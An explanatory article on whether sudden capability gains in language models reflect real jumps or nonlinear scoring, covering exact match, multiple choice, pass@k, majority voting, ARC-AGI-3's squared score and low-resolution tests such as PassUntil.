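# Nonlinear scoring and whether AI capability gains are really sudden

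## What it means for a capability to appear suddenly

A language model continues text, and researchers judge its abilities by setting it questions and counting the right answers. Developers often train one design at several sizes, and sometimes the count stays near zero for the small versions and rises sharply for a large one. The standard example is GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI described in 2020. Its eight versions ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that when adding two three-digit numbers, every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the 13-billion version scored 8% and the 175-billion version scored 80%. A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such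 cases "emergent abilities", the name still used in debates about them.

Whether an ability appeared as suddenly as its score rose depends on how the two are related. The underlying quantity is whatever one assumes is improving, such as the probability of getting one digit right. A readout is any number researchers compute from a model's outputs to judge the model, and a scoring transform is the function that maps the underlying quantity to the readout. Nonlinear scoring transforms cause most of the difficulty in telling whether the ability itself appeared suddenly.

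### From a probability to a point on a chart

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Suppose a model is adding 412 and 356, and each digit of the answer, 768, is one token (some models use one token for a whole three-digit number). Its per-token probabilities for the right answer might be 0.9 for the 7, then 0.8 for the 6, then 0.7 for the 8. Researchers mostly work with the negative logarithm of such a probability, called the cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Here the three losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 nats, and they average 0.23. A loss of zero would mean the model was completely certain of the right token.

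Whether an improvement looks sudden can depend on whether it is measured in probability or loss. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right token probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Their loss falls by the same 2.3 nats at each step, but the probability rises by 0.009 at the first step and 0.9 at the last. Converting between the two measures is a monotone transform, so it preserves the models' ranking but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which determine whether an improvement looks sudden.

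A program then turns the probabilities into an answer. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the first model writes 768 about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). If it always takes the most probable token, a tiny shift in probability can change the answer. A model that gives 0.49 to the correct first digit and 0.51 to a wrong one fails every time, while a model with those two numbers swapped always gets that digit right. Exact match then scores the answer 1 if the whole of it is right and 0 otherwise, so 769 and 12 both earn 0.

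*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly scores on individual multiple-choice questions correlated with training computation in five families of openly available models. It repeated the measurement at each step in converting the log-probability of the right choice into a right-or-wrong mark. On the ARC Challenge test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability. Converting log-probability into probability left the rank correlations unchanged because the conversion is monotone. Dividing by the total probability of the available choices cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the final right-or-wrong mark lowered it again. The correlations weaken because these last two scores also depend on the probabilities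 of the wrong choices. If the probability of the right choice rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while that of the only wrong choice rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the mark falls from 1 to 0 even though the model has improved on the right choice.

Averaging scores across questions also changes the shape of the curve. If each of a hundred questions flips from wrong to right at a particular model size, the average rises gradually when those sizes are spread out and jumps when they are close together, even though each question flips just as abruptly in both cases.

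Finally, the chart itself can make a gain look sudden. Developers tend to multiply size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes) from one model to the next, so charts usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step is a multiplication, say by ten. A gain that is steady per unit of compute curves sharply upward on such an axis. In the GPT-3 sums, accuracy rose by roughly 1 point per extra billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and by 0.44 points per extra billion from there to 175 billion. The curve therefore flattens at 13 billion on an ordinary axis but bends upward there on a logarithmic one. Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the logarithmic axis suits the way people scale models, and that a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters stays visible on an ordinary axis. That seems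 right, but accuracy rose less in total over that range than it did from 13 to 175 billion.

Percentages also distort changes near 0% and 100%, so statisticians often replace them with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, and an 80% rate has log-odds of 1.4. The logistic curve converts log-odds x back to a success rate of 1/(1 + e^−x). As x rises steadily through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, tracing an S-shape with most of the rise in the middle. GPT-3's gains in arithmetic look less abrupt in log-odds. Its scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to −4.6, −2.4 and 1.4, so the second gain is about ten times the first in percentage points but less than twice the first in log-odds. No rule makes either scale the right one for arithmetic.

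### The smooth background

What made the leaps surprising was the regularity around them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the average loss on ordinary text fell along a simple curve,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute, optimally spent, the exponent is 0.050, so a tenfold increase takes about 11% off the loss. Such a formula is a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and people in the field call an empirical regularity of this kind a scaling law. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

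Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the formula to L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and E is the lowest loss any model can reach, given that text is partly unpredictable. They also showed that parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tests, though both were trained with the same compute budget. An apparent threshold at a certain parameter count may therefore depend a good deal on how much text the developers used.

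*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can change between experimental regimes. Within the range where the law holds, though, a developer can forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones.

The forecast is for an average over a huge variety of text, of which three-digit sums are a tiny part. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Even when the loss on a single question improves smoothly, the answers can change in distinct stages. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test in which GPT-3-style models of increasing size had to name the first and second presidents of the United States.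 The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly, but the tiny models gave those answers no significant probability, larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones got both right.

### Emergent abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, saw the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities as a policy problem. Developers can work out in advance what a given improvement in loss will cost, which makes investing less risky and speeds up the building of large models. But because the models' abilities are unpredictable, it is hard to foresee what they will do once they are in use. Three-digit addition is harmless, but a harmful ability could follow the same curve, and a laboratory that ran its safety tests on small models would then fail to detect it.

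Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance typically stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. They liken this to a phase transition in physics. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) call this definition the most used in the academic literature.

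"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an example from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA rose sharply at 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOPs, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs (540 billion parameters), without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

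The threshold at which a capability appears depends on the accuracy required and the model tested. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got 8% of the additions right, but a stricter reader might have put it at 175 billion. They stress that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks at which the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near random. The threshold for arithmetic has since fallen considerably. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) measured 100% accuracy on three-digit addition for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, though only on sums that never required carrying.

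Depending on the task, GPT-3's performance rose suddenly with model size, rose gradually or stayed flat. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports that performance on unscrambling words tended to grow smoothly with size and that no version could read a reversed word. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look like emergence when a later critique argued that many of the sudden gains are artefacts of scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes that critique as its starting point.

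### Four things that "sudden" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "sudden" means. Someone who calls a capability gain sudden may mean that it was a jump, with the quantity changing a lot between two neighbouring points. It would be a jump, for example, if a model with 1,000,000 parameters scored 50% and one with 1,000,001 scored 90%. This would also be the most worrying case for safety testing, because testers would get no warning from intermediate models.

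A kink is an abrupt change in slope. A car that speeds up from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour covers the road faster from then on, but it does not skip any of it. The dispute over whether AI progress sped up after 2024 is about a kink, so evidence of a leap on a single benchmark does little to settle it.

A sudden gain can also be a steep but smooth rise, which a logistic curve naturally describes. If models of intermediate scale were trained, they would get intermediate scores. How steep the rise looks depends on how performance is scored and on the choice of horizontal axis, as GPT-3's arithmetic results show.

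Finally, people call a rise sudden when nobody predicted it, which depends on the forecasters as well as the curve. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water at sea level boils at 100 °C, and a gradual improvement can surprise everyone if no one was measuring it. Wei bases much of his case on this sense of the word. He writes that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models with half the compute. Better forecasting could in principle remove this kind of suddenness without changing the curve.

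The 2022 definition covers both a steep curve and a failed prediction, and the comparison with phase transitions also suggests a jump. Physicists and biologists use a different criterion. In the view of David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, which Berti and colleagues adopt, emergence requires an internal reorganisation that permits a simpler description of the system. On this view, an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a reorganisation.

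### Why a handful of models cannot prove a jump

Any finite set of points on a chart fits both continuous and discontinuous curves, so no collection of trained models, however large, can prove a mathematical discontinuity. Wei grants that this objection is reasonable in theory, but replies that models do not come in finely graded sizes in practice, and that the flat performance below the threshold would give no hint of the rise in any case. This reply more or less gives up the claim that capability jumps discontinuously, and defends the claim that its rise was not predicted.

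The measured points set a minimum steepness for the curve but no maximum. GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% on three-digit sums while its size grew about 13-fold. If the true curve is smooth, then somewhere in that gap it climbs at a rate of at least 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. The climb may have been spread evenly across the gap or confined to a small part of it.

Whether a gain looks sudden depends on how steep it is relative to the spacing of the data. Suppose that a score needs a tenfold increase in model size to rise from 10% to 90%. Testing models at every doubling in size would put at least three points on the slope, enough to show that the rise was gradual. If the models were 13-fold apart, the whole rise could fall between two of them. Researchers often have very few points to work with. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024)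 used four model configurations, acknowledged that they gave only a limited view of the curve's true shape, and fitted a straight line to avoid reading too much into them. Testing a few more models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with the same design and training data, would narrow down how steeply GPT-3's arithmetic improved.

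## How scoring rules turn steady improvement into a steep rise

### All-or-nothing scoring

GPT-3 earned credit for a three-digit sum only if every digit was right. Suppose a model gets each step of an answer right with probability p, and success on one step does not affect the others. It then gets all L steps right with probability p^L. A step might be a digit, a token or a line of a proof. (L counts steps here; it no longer stands for the loss.) Because the probabilities multiply, long answers are very sensitive to small changes in p:

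| Chance of getting one step right | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 60.5% |

In the last column, raising per-step reliability by nine points takes the model from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. The slope of p^L is L·p^(L−1), so for fifty steps the score rises by about 0.3 points per point of p when p is near 90%, and by about 31 points when p is near 99%. If p improved at a constant rate, the score would barely move for a long time and then rise steeply.

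If we count mistakes in the same outputs instead, the expected number of wrong steps is L(1−p), which falls linearly as p rises. For fifty steps, it is 5, 2.5 and 0.5 in the three rows of the table. When mistakes are rare, p^L is close to e^(−L(1−p)), so exact match depends almost entirely on the average number of mistakes per answer. Exact match is about 10% at 2.3 mistakes per answer, 50% at 0.7 and 90% at 0.1.

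### Longer answers delay the rise

All of this steepness is relative to p. Charts of emergent abilities have model size on the horizontal axis, so it also matters how p changes with size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the critique that blamed many sudden gains on scoring, built a simple model of this. They assume that the loss per token on a task is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since p is e to the power of minus the loss,

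accuracy = p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α).

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses the power law only as an illustration and says in a footnote that tokens are not really independent. According to the paper, when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the formula gives a sharp and unpredictable rise for longer answers, much like the published cases of emergence.

The formula does give a flat stretch followed by a rise, but the rise is no sharper for a long answer than for a short one. Moving L inside the bracket gives

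accuracy = exp(−(N / (c·L^(1/|α|)))^α),

which is the formula for a one-token answer with a larger constant. On a logarithmic axis, a larger constant slides the whole curve to the right, by ln L/|α| in natural-log units, and leaves its shape unchanged.

The width of the rise can be calculated the same way. Accuracy is 10% when L·(N/c)^α equals 2.30 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.1) and 90% when it equals 0.105. The ratio between these is about 22, so for any L, N has to grow by a factor of 22^(1/|α|), or 1.34/|α| orders of magnitude, to raise accuracy from 10% to 90%.

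This is consistent with the table, where long answers were much more sensitive to p, because p approaches 1 more and more slowly as the model grows. Accuracy on a one-token answer rises from 10% to 90% as p does the same. Accuracy on a fifty-token answer rises by the same amount while p moves only from 95.5% to 99.8%, but the loss has to fall 22-fold in both cases. In this model, the slower growth of p near 1 exactly cancels the greater sensitivity of p^L.

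A longer answer mainly raises the model size needed for success. If |α| is 0.5, an answer ten times as long needs a model a hundred times as large for the same accuracy. On a linear axis, accuracy on the longer task rises more gradually, because each level of accuracy needs a model larger by the same factor. But length also changes which part of the curve a chart shows. The smallest models may already score well above zero on a one-token task, while the same models score near zero on a longer one. Accuracy also climbs away from zero faster than it approaches 100%. With |α| at 1, doubling the model takes accuracy from 1% to 10%, but getting from 90% to 99% takes a tenfold increase. A chart that includes the near-zero scores will therefore show a long flat stretch and then an abrupt start to the rise.

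The steepness of the climb depends on α alone. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, 0.076, going from 10% to 90% would take almost 18 factors of ten in model size, while the whole GPT-3 family spans about three. To get from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, as GPT-3 did on three-digit sums, |α| has to be about 0.93, twelve times as large. The formula then gives about half a percent at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the scores of under 1% for smaller versions. If the formula is roughly right, all-or-nothing scoring can explain why the small versions scored near zero, but not the speed of the climb, which came from a loss on arithmetic that fell far faster than the average loss on text.

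The shift result also assumes that the loss can fall to zero. That is reasonable for sums, which have one right answer, but less so for text that could continue in several acceptable ways. If some loss remains however large the model gets, a longer answer lowers the highest possible exact-match score as well as delaying the rise. With a remaining loss of 0.01 nats per token, exact match cannot exceed 61% on a fifty-token answer or 1% on a five-hundred-token one.

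### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

For a single question, p^L can give the exact chance that a whole answer is right even if the steps aren't independent. That chance is always the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on, so p^L is exact if p is the geometric mean of those chances. The formula can be inaccurate when researchers average p over many questions before raising it to the power L.

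A model might get every step right on half of a test's questions and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability would be 90% per step, which corresponds in the table to scores of 35% on ten-step answers and 0.5% on fifty-step answers. Its actual scores would be 55% and 50%, because all the mistakes fall in one half of the test. When errors cluster like this, raising the average p to the power L gives too low a score and exaggerates how steeply the score depends on p. In the extreme case, where each answer is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the score equals p at any answer length.

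Self-correction also raises the score above p^L, and the rise can be sudden. If a model notices and repairs a share q of its wrong steps before it gives a final answer, the probability that each step ends up right is 1 − (1−p)(1−q). When first-try accuracy p is 95% and q is 80%, this probability is 99%, and the score on a fifty-step task rises from 7.7% without self-correction to 60.5% with it. Anyone who calculated p from the score alone would wrongly conclude that the model had become more accurate on its first try. Increases in the estimated length of task a model can finish can be misread in the same way.

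A model can correct a mistake only in text that is not scored. If it reasons before it answers, it can abandon a bad line of reasoning, but it cannot take back a wrong token in an answer that a program compares character by character. When one mistake leads to others, the later ones do not affect exact match, because the first already reduces the score to zero, but they do worsen a score based on the number of mistakes.

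### Thresholds and multiple choice

Under exact match, a smooth change in p still produces a smooth change in the score. Some other scoring rules have a threshold, such as whether a program compiles or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a short proof that if a hidden score improves continuously and a benchmark reports only whether it has reached the threshold, the reported result jumps when the hidden score crosses it.

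In practice, performance varies between attempts, which smooths the jump. Suppose performance is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the pass mark is τ. The chance of passing is then Φ((μ − τ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and it rises from 10% to 90% as the mean rises by 2.56σ. If the pass mark is 60, the mean has to rise from about 47 to 73 when σ is 10, but only from about 57 to 63 when σ is 2. If two models improved at the same rate, the pass rate of the more consistent one would rise more suddenly.

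In a multiple-choice test, the right option usually has to be more probable than every wrong one, so the threshold varies. With four options, the right one needs more than 25% if the wrong ones share the rest equally, and more than 50% if one wrong option has all the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while its accuracy stays at zero, because a wrong answer is always slightly more probable.

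A continuous rule would reflect that improvement. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With two options, it would fall from 1.96 to about 0.61 in this example. Replacing the threshold removes the jump there, but progress can still be irregular because the wrong choices' share of the probability fluctuates as models grow. In their work on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that converting the right choice's share of the probability into a Brier score barely changed its correlation with training compute.

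### Several attempts at one question

Developers often let a model try a question several times. Under best-of-k scoring, also called pass@k, the question counts as solved if any of the k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the score is 1 − (1−s)^k. This reverses the logic of exact match, since the model fails only if all k attempts fail. If s is 1%, the score is 1% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

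More attempts make the rise come earlier, much as longer answers delay it. With a hundred attempts, the score goes from 10% to 90% as s goes from about 0.1% to 2.3%, which is again a factor of about 22. If s grows as a power of model size while it is small, extra attempts shift the curve to the left on a logarithmic axis without making it much steeper. Models in this range would all score below 3% on single attempts and look equally incapable, while best-of-100 would show most of the climb.

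Best-of-k needs a way to recognise a right answer, such as a test suite for code. Without one, a system can sample several answers and return the most common. With only two possible answers, this vote acts as a threshold at 50% accuracy per attempt, and more votes make the threshold sharper. With 101 votes, raising a model's accuracy per attempt from 40% to 60% raises the accuracy of the vote from about 2% to about 98%. With many possible answers, the right one might win with only 20% of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more.

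The two rules can therefore diverge as the number of attempts grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that best-of-k keeps rising on every question the model has any chance of solving, whereas voting levels off after a few dozen attempts at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the remaining questions, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

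A change to the model, or to how one samples from it, can move best-of-n and voting scores in opposite directions. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes this for power sampling, a method that raises the probabilities of a model's possible outputs to an exponent before drawing from them. This can raise the total probability of right answers while raising the probability of the top wrong answer even more. For example, if the right answer goes from 30% to 35% and the top wrong answer from 25% to 40%, best-of-10 improves from 97% to 99%, but the result of a vote over many samples changes from right to wrong.

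### Averages over easy and hard questions

Averaging over questions of differing difficulty usually makes a benchmark's rise gentler, and the threshold example shows by how much. Suppose that the bars also vary from question to question, following a normal distribution with standard deviation d. The average pass rate then goes from 10% to 90% over a distance of

2.56·√(σ² + d²).

If σ is 1, that distance is 2.6 when every question has the same bar and 8.1 when d is 3. A benchmark score can only rise steeply if success on the individual questions rises steeply and the questions are of similar difficulty. Three-digit sums are fairly similar in difficulty, although some need carrying. The questions vary much more in a test that mixes primary-school reading with university physics.

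Answer length is one source of spread in difficulty. In the power-law model above, reaching the same accuracy on a hundred-token answer as on a one-token answer takes a model 2/|α| orders of magnitude larger, while accuracy at either length climbs from 10% to 90% over only 1.34/|α| orders of magnitude. Scores on a benchmark that mixes such answers would therefore rise gradually over a wide range of model sizes, and splitting the benchmark by length would reveal a series of steeper climbs. Developers who build a new benchmark by discarding every question that current models can answer may narrow the spread of difficulty, which would make a later rise look more abrupt.

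Spread in difficulty also affects how much repeated attempts help. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts overall. If it has a 10% chance on every question, ten attempts will solve 65% of the questions. If it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 10%. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, spread in difficulty can lower the best-of-k score but never raise it.

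Variation in difficulty between questions can also change the mathematical form of the curve. On any one question, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. But if the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of failure is 1/(k + 1), so 9% of questions remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Progress slows because the remaining questions are increasingly the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the benchmark average follows a power law in k if and only if the distribution of success rates also follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same limiting behaviour from the distribution of difficulties.

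The same averaging applies to p^L, with task length L in place of the number of attempts. Suppose reliability per step averages 90% but varies between questions with density 9p^8, which puts most questions close to 100% and a few much lower. The average exact-match score is then 9/(9 + L), or 47% for ten steps and 15% for fifty, compared with 35% and 0.5% in the table. Scores on long tasks fall much more slowly than 0.9^L because a few questions on which the model is extremely reliable keep the average up.

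### The squared score in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, released a benchmark in March 2026 whose scoring rule contains an explicit power. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces it, defines the score for a completed level as

(h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who finished the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. A model that needs twice the human number of actions scores 25%. Without the square, it would score 50%:

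| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score without the square | Score with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times as many | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 20% | 4% |

The foundation squares the ratio because it considers a score of 50% too generous for a player who wastes half its moves, and wants to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalises exploration heavily. If a person clears a level in ten moves, a model that spends ten moves learning the controls and then plays ten perfect moves loses three-quarters of the credit.

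Squaring the ratio makes progress look slower at first and faster later. A model that cuts its actions from three times the human number to twice gains 14 points, where the plain ratio would give it 17. Cutting them from twice the human number to parity gains 75 points instead of 50. Squaring also magnifies the effect of changing the baseline. If the human figure for a level changes from 10 actions to 12, a model that takes 24 goes from 17% to 25% without playing any differently. In April 2026 the foundation changed its baselines from the second-best human player to the median, and also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the two changes together added about half a point to the scores of both humans and AI systems.

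The sources differ slightly on that maximum. The equation in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's description and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both put the limit at 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula as the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)², so the cap seems to apply after squaring.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. The best model at its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the Standard harness, a common software set-up in which a model can carry its own notes from one turn to the next. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions explains very little of this rise. The foundation ends a run once a model has used about five times the human number of actions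 on a level, so any completed level scores at least about 4%, compared with 20% if the ratio were not squared. Removing the square can therefore multiply a score by five at most, which would put Opus 4.6 at no more than 2.5%.

The square also matters little for the strongest models. ARC Prize found what it calls a "binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model that has worked out how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on levels they could solve. On a second set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Squaring has no effect on a score of 0 or 1, so it hardly changes the results of a model that either fails a level or plays it at a human standard.

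Other parts of the scoring rule could do much more to steepen the rise. A model must finish each level before it can try the next, an unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. Suppose a model has the same chance of clearing each level it reaches, and clears levels as efficiently as a human. Its chance of clearing level 3 is then the cube of that chance, and its chance of clearing level 5 is the fifth power, which is p^L again. A 10% chance per level gives an expected score of 0.8%, a 50% chance gives 12% and a 90% chance gives 69%. Real levels get harder as a game goes on, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but they show that the chance of clearing a level could have risen quite steadily between Opus 4.6 and Astra while the total score went from under 1% to over 60%.

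## How small tests and widely spaced models create apparent jumps

Developers estimate success rates from a limited number of questions, so a model that succeeds occasionally can still score zero. If they also test only a few model sizes, a gradual rise between two of them can look like a jump.

### What a score of zero rules out

The resolution of a test is the smallest difference in success rate it can show. With n questions, scores move in steps of 1/n, so a 100-question test can give 0% or 1% but nothing in between. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating a coin's bias from a single toss, which can only give an estimate of 0% or 100% heads. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about 90% of the time (0.999^100 = 0.905). Otherwise it will usually score 1%, ten times its true rate.

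Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, show that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit on its true rate is

1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n. A model that fails all 100 questions could therefore have a success rate of up to 3%, and one that fails all of 20 questions could have a rate of up to 14%.

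Long runs of zeros do occur on hard tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on competitive programming. All 20 scored 0% on the hard problems, and ten also scored 0% on the medium problems. The other medium scores are all multiples of about 1.4%, which suggests that there were 71 medium problems. With that many problems, a model that scored 0% could still have a true success rate of up to 4%. The ten models that scored 0% on the medium problems also differed in ability, since their scores on the easy problems ranged from 8.5% to 29.6%.

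All-or-nothing scoring makes such zeros more likely. The model in the previous section gets 90% of steps right, so it gets about 0.5% of fifty-step answers entirely right and has a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 of them. But those 100 answers contain 5,000 steps, and scoring each step separately would measure the model's per-step accuracy to within about a percentage point.

### Zeros followed by a leap

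Suppose that each of five models succeeds ten times as often as the one before:

| Model | True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0005% | 99.95% |
| B | 0.005% | 99.5% |
| C | 0.05% | 95% |
| D | 0.5% | 61% |
| E | 5% | 0.6% |

There is a 57% chance that models A to D all score zero. If they do, model E's score of about 5% makes the ability look sudden.

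On a logarithmic score axis, the true rates lie on a straight line, but the measured zeros cannot be plotted because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Wei mentions this problem and suggests plotting the error rate instead. However, the error rate falls only from 99.9995% to 95% across these five models, so the first four still look level. A chart that showed each zero as a range from 0% to 3% would be more informative. The straight line passes through all four ranges, but so does a curve on which models A to D cannot do the task at all.

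On a linear axis, the rise would look abrupt even with perfect measurement, because the first four models would all sit in the bottom half-percent of the chart. Better measurement would mainly improve the forecast. Someone who knew the first four models' true rates could extrapolate to 5% for model E, which they couldn't do from four measured scores of zero.

A tester needs about 3/p questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, where p is the model's true success rate. That means 600 questions for model D and 600,000 for model A. New sums are easy to generate, and when Schaeffer and colleagues added more of them, they found that even GPT-3's smaller versions sometimes succeeded. New programming problems take far more work to write, and HumanEval, a common programming test, has only 164.

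### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increase the number of attempts at each question instead. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly, drawing its tokens at random, until r of its answers are right. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

r/K,

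and the test score is the average over all questions. They set r to 1 or 2 and limit the attempts to 10,000 per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks.

Without a limit on attempts, the method takes r/p attempts on average to record r successes from a model with success rate p. That is two attempts per success at a 50% success rate and 100,000 at 0.001%. The available computing power therefore limits how low a success rate the method can measure. Even with 100,000 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 0.001% has a 37% chance of failing every one.

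Hu and colleagues note that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable. This estimate is too high on average when r is small. If r is 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because an early lucky success gives a very large value. When r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias. The bias may not have affected the HumanEval results, since the paper's listed rates for two of the problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests a fixed number of attempts.

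To test whether such small rates allow forecasts, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. One series learned from code and the other from a mixture of code and text. They used the six smaller models to predict how the largest would perform, according to the paper before its training started. They assumed the power-law model from the previous section, which in their notation is

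success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α)),

with c and α both positive. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line, ln(−ln(rate)) = ln c − α·ln N.

They fitted this formula both to the average over each test and to each question separately, because questions improve at very different speeds. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion one reached only 0.8%. Besides HumanEval, the tasks were Date Understanding, which requires reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie, which requires naming a film from a row of emojis. The results for the 2.4-billion models were:

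| Task and training data | Actual rate | Prediction from the test average | Prediction question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual rate. That was the most accurate of the four predictions, while the one for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. Such a close match must be partly luck, since measuring a 6% rate that precisely would take tens of millions of attempts. Even so, the method gave useful forecasts for rates so low that a model would probably score zero with one attempt per question.

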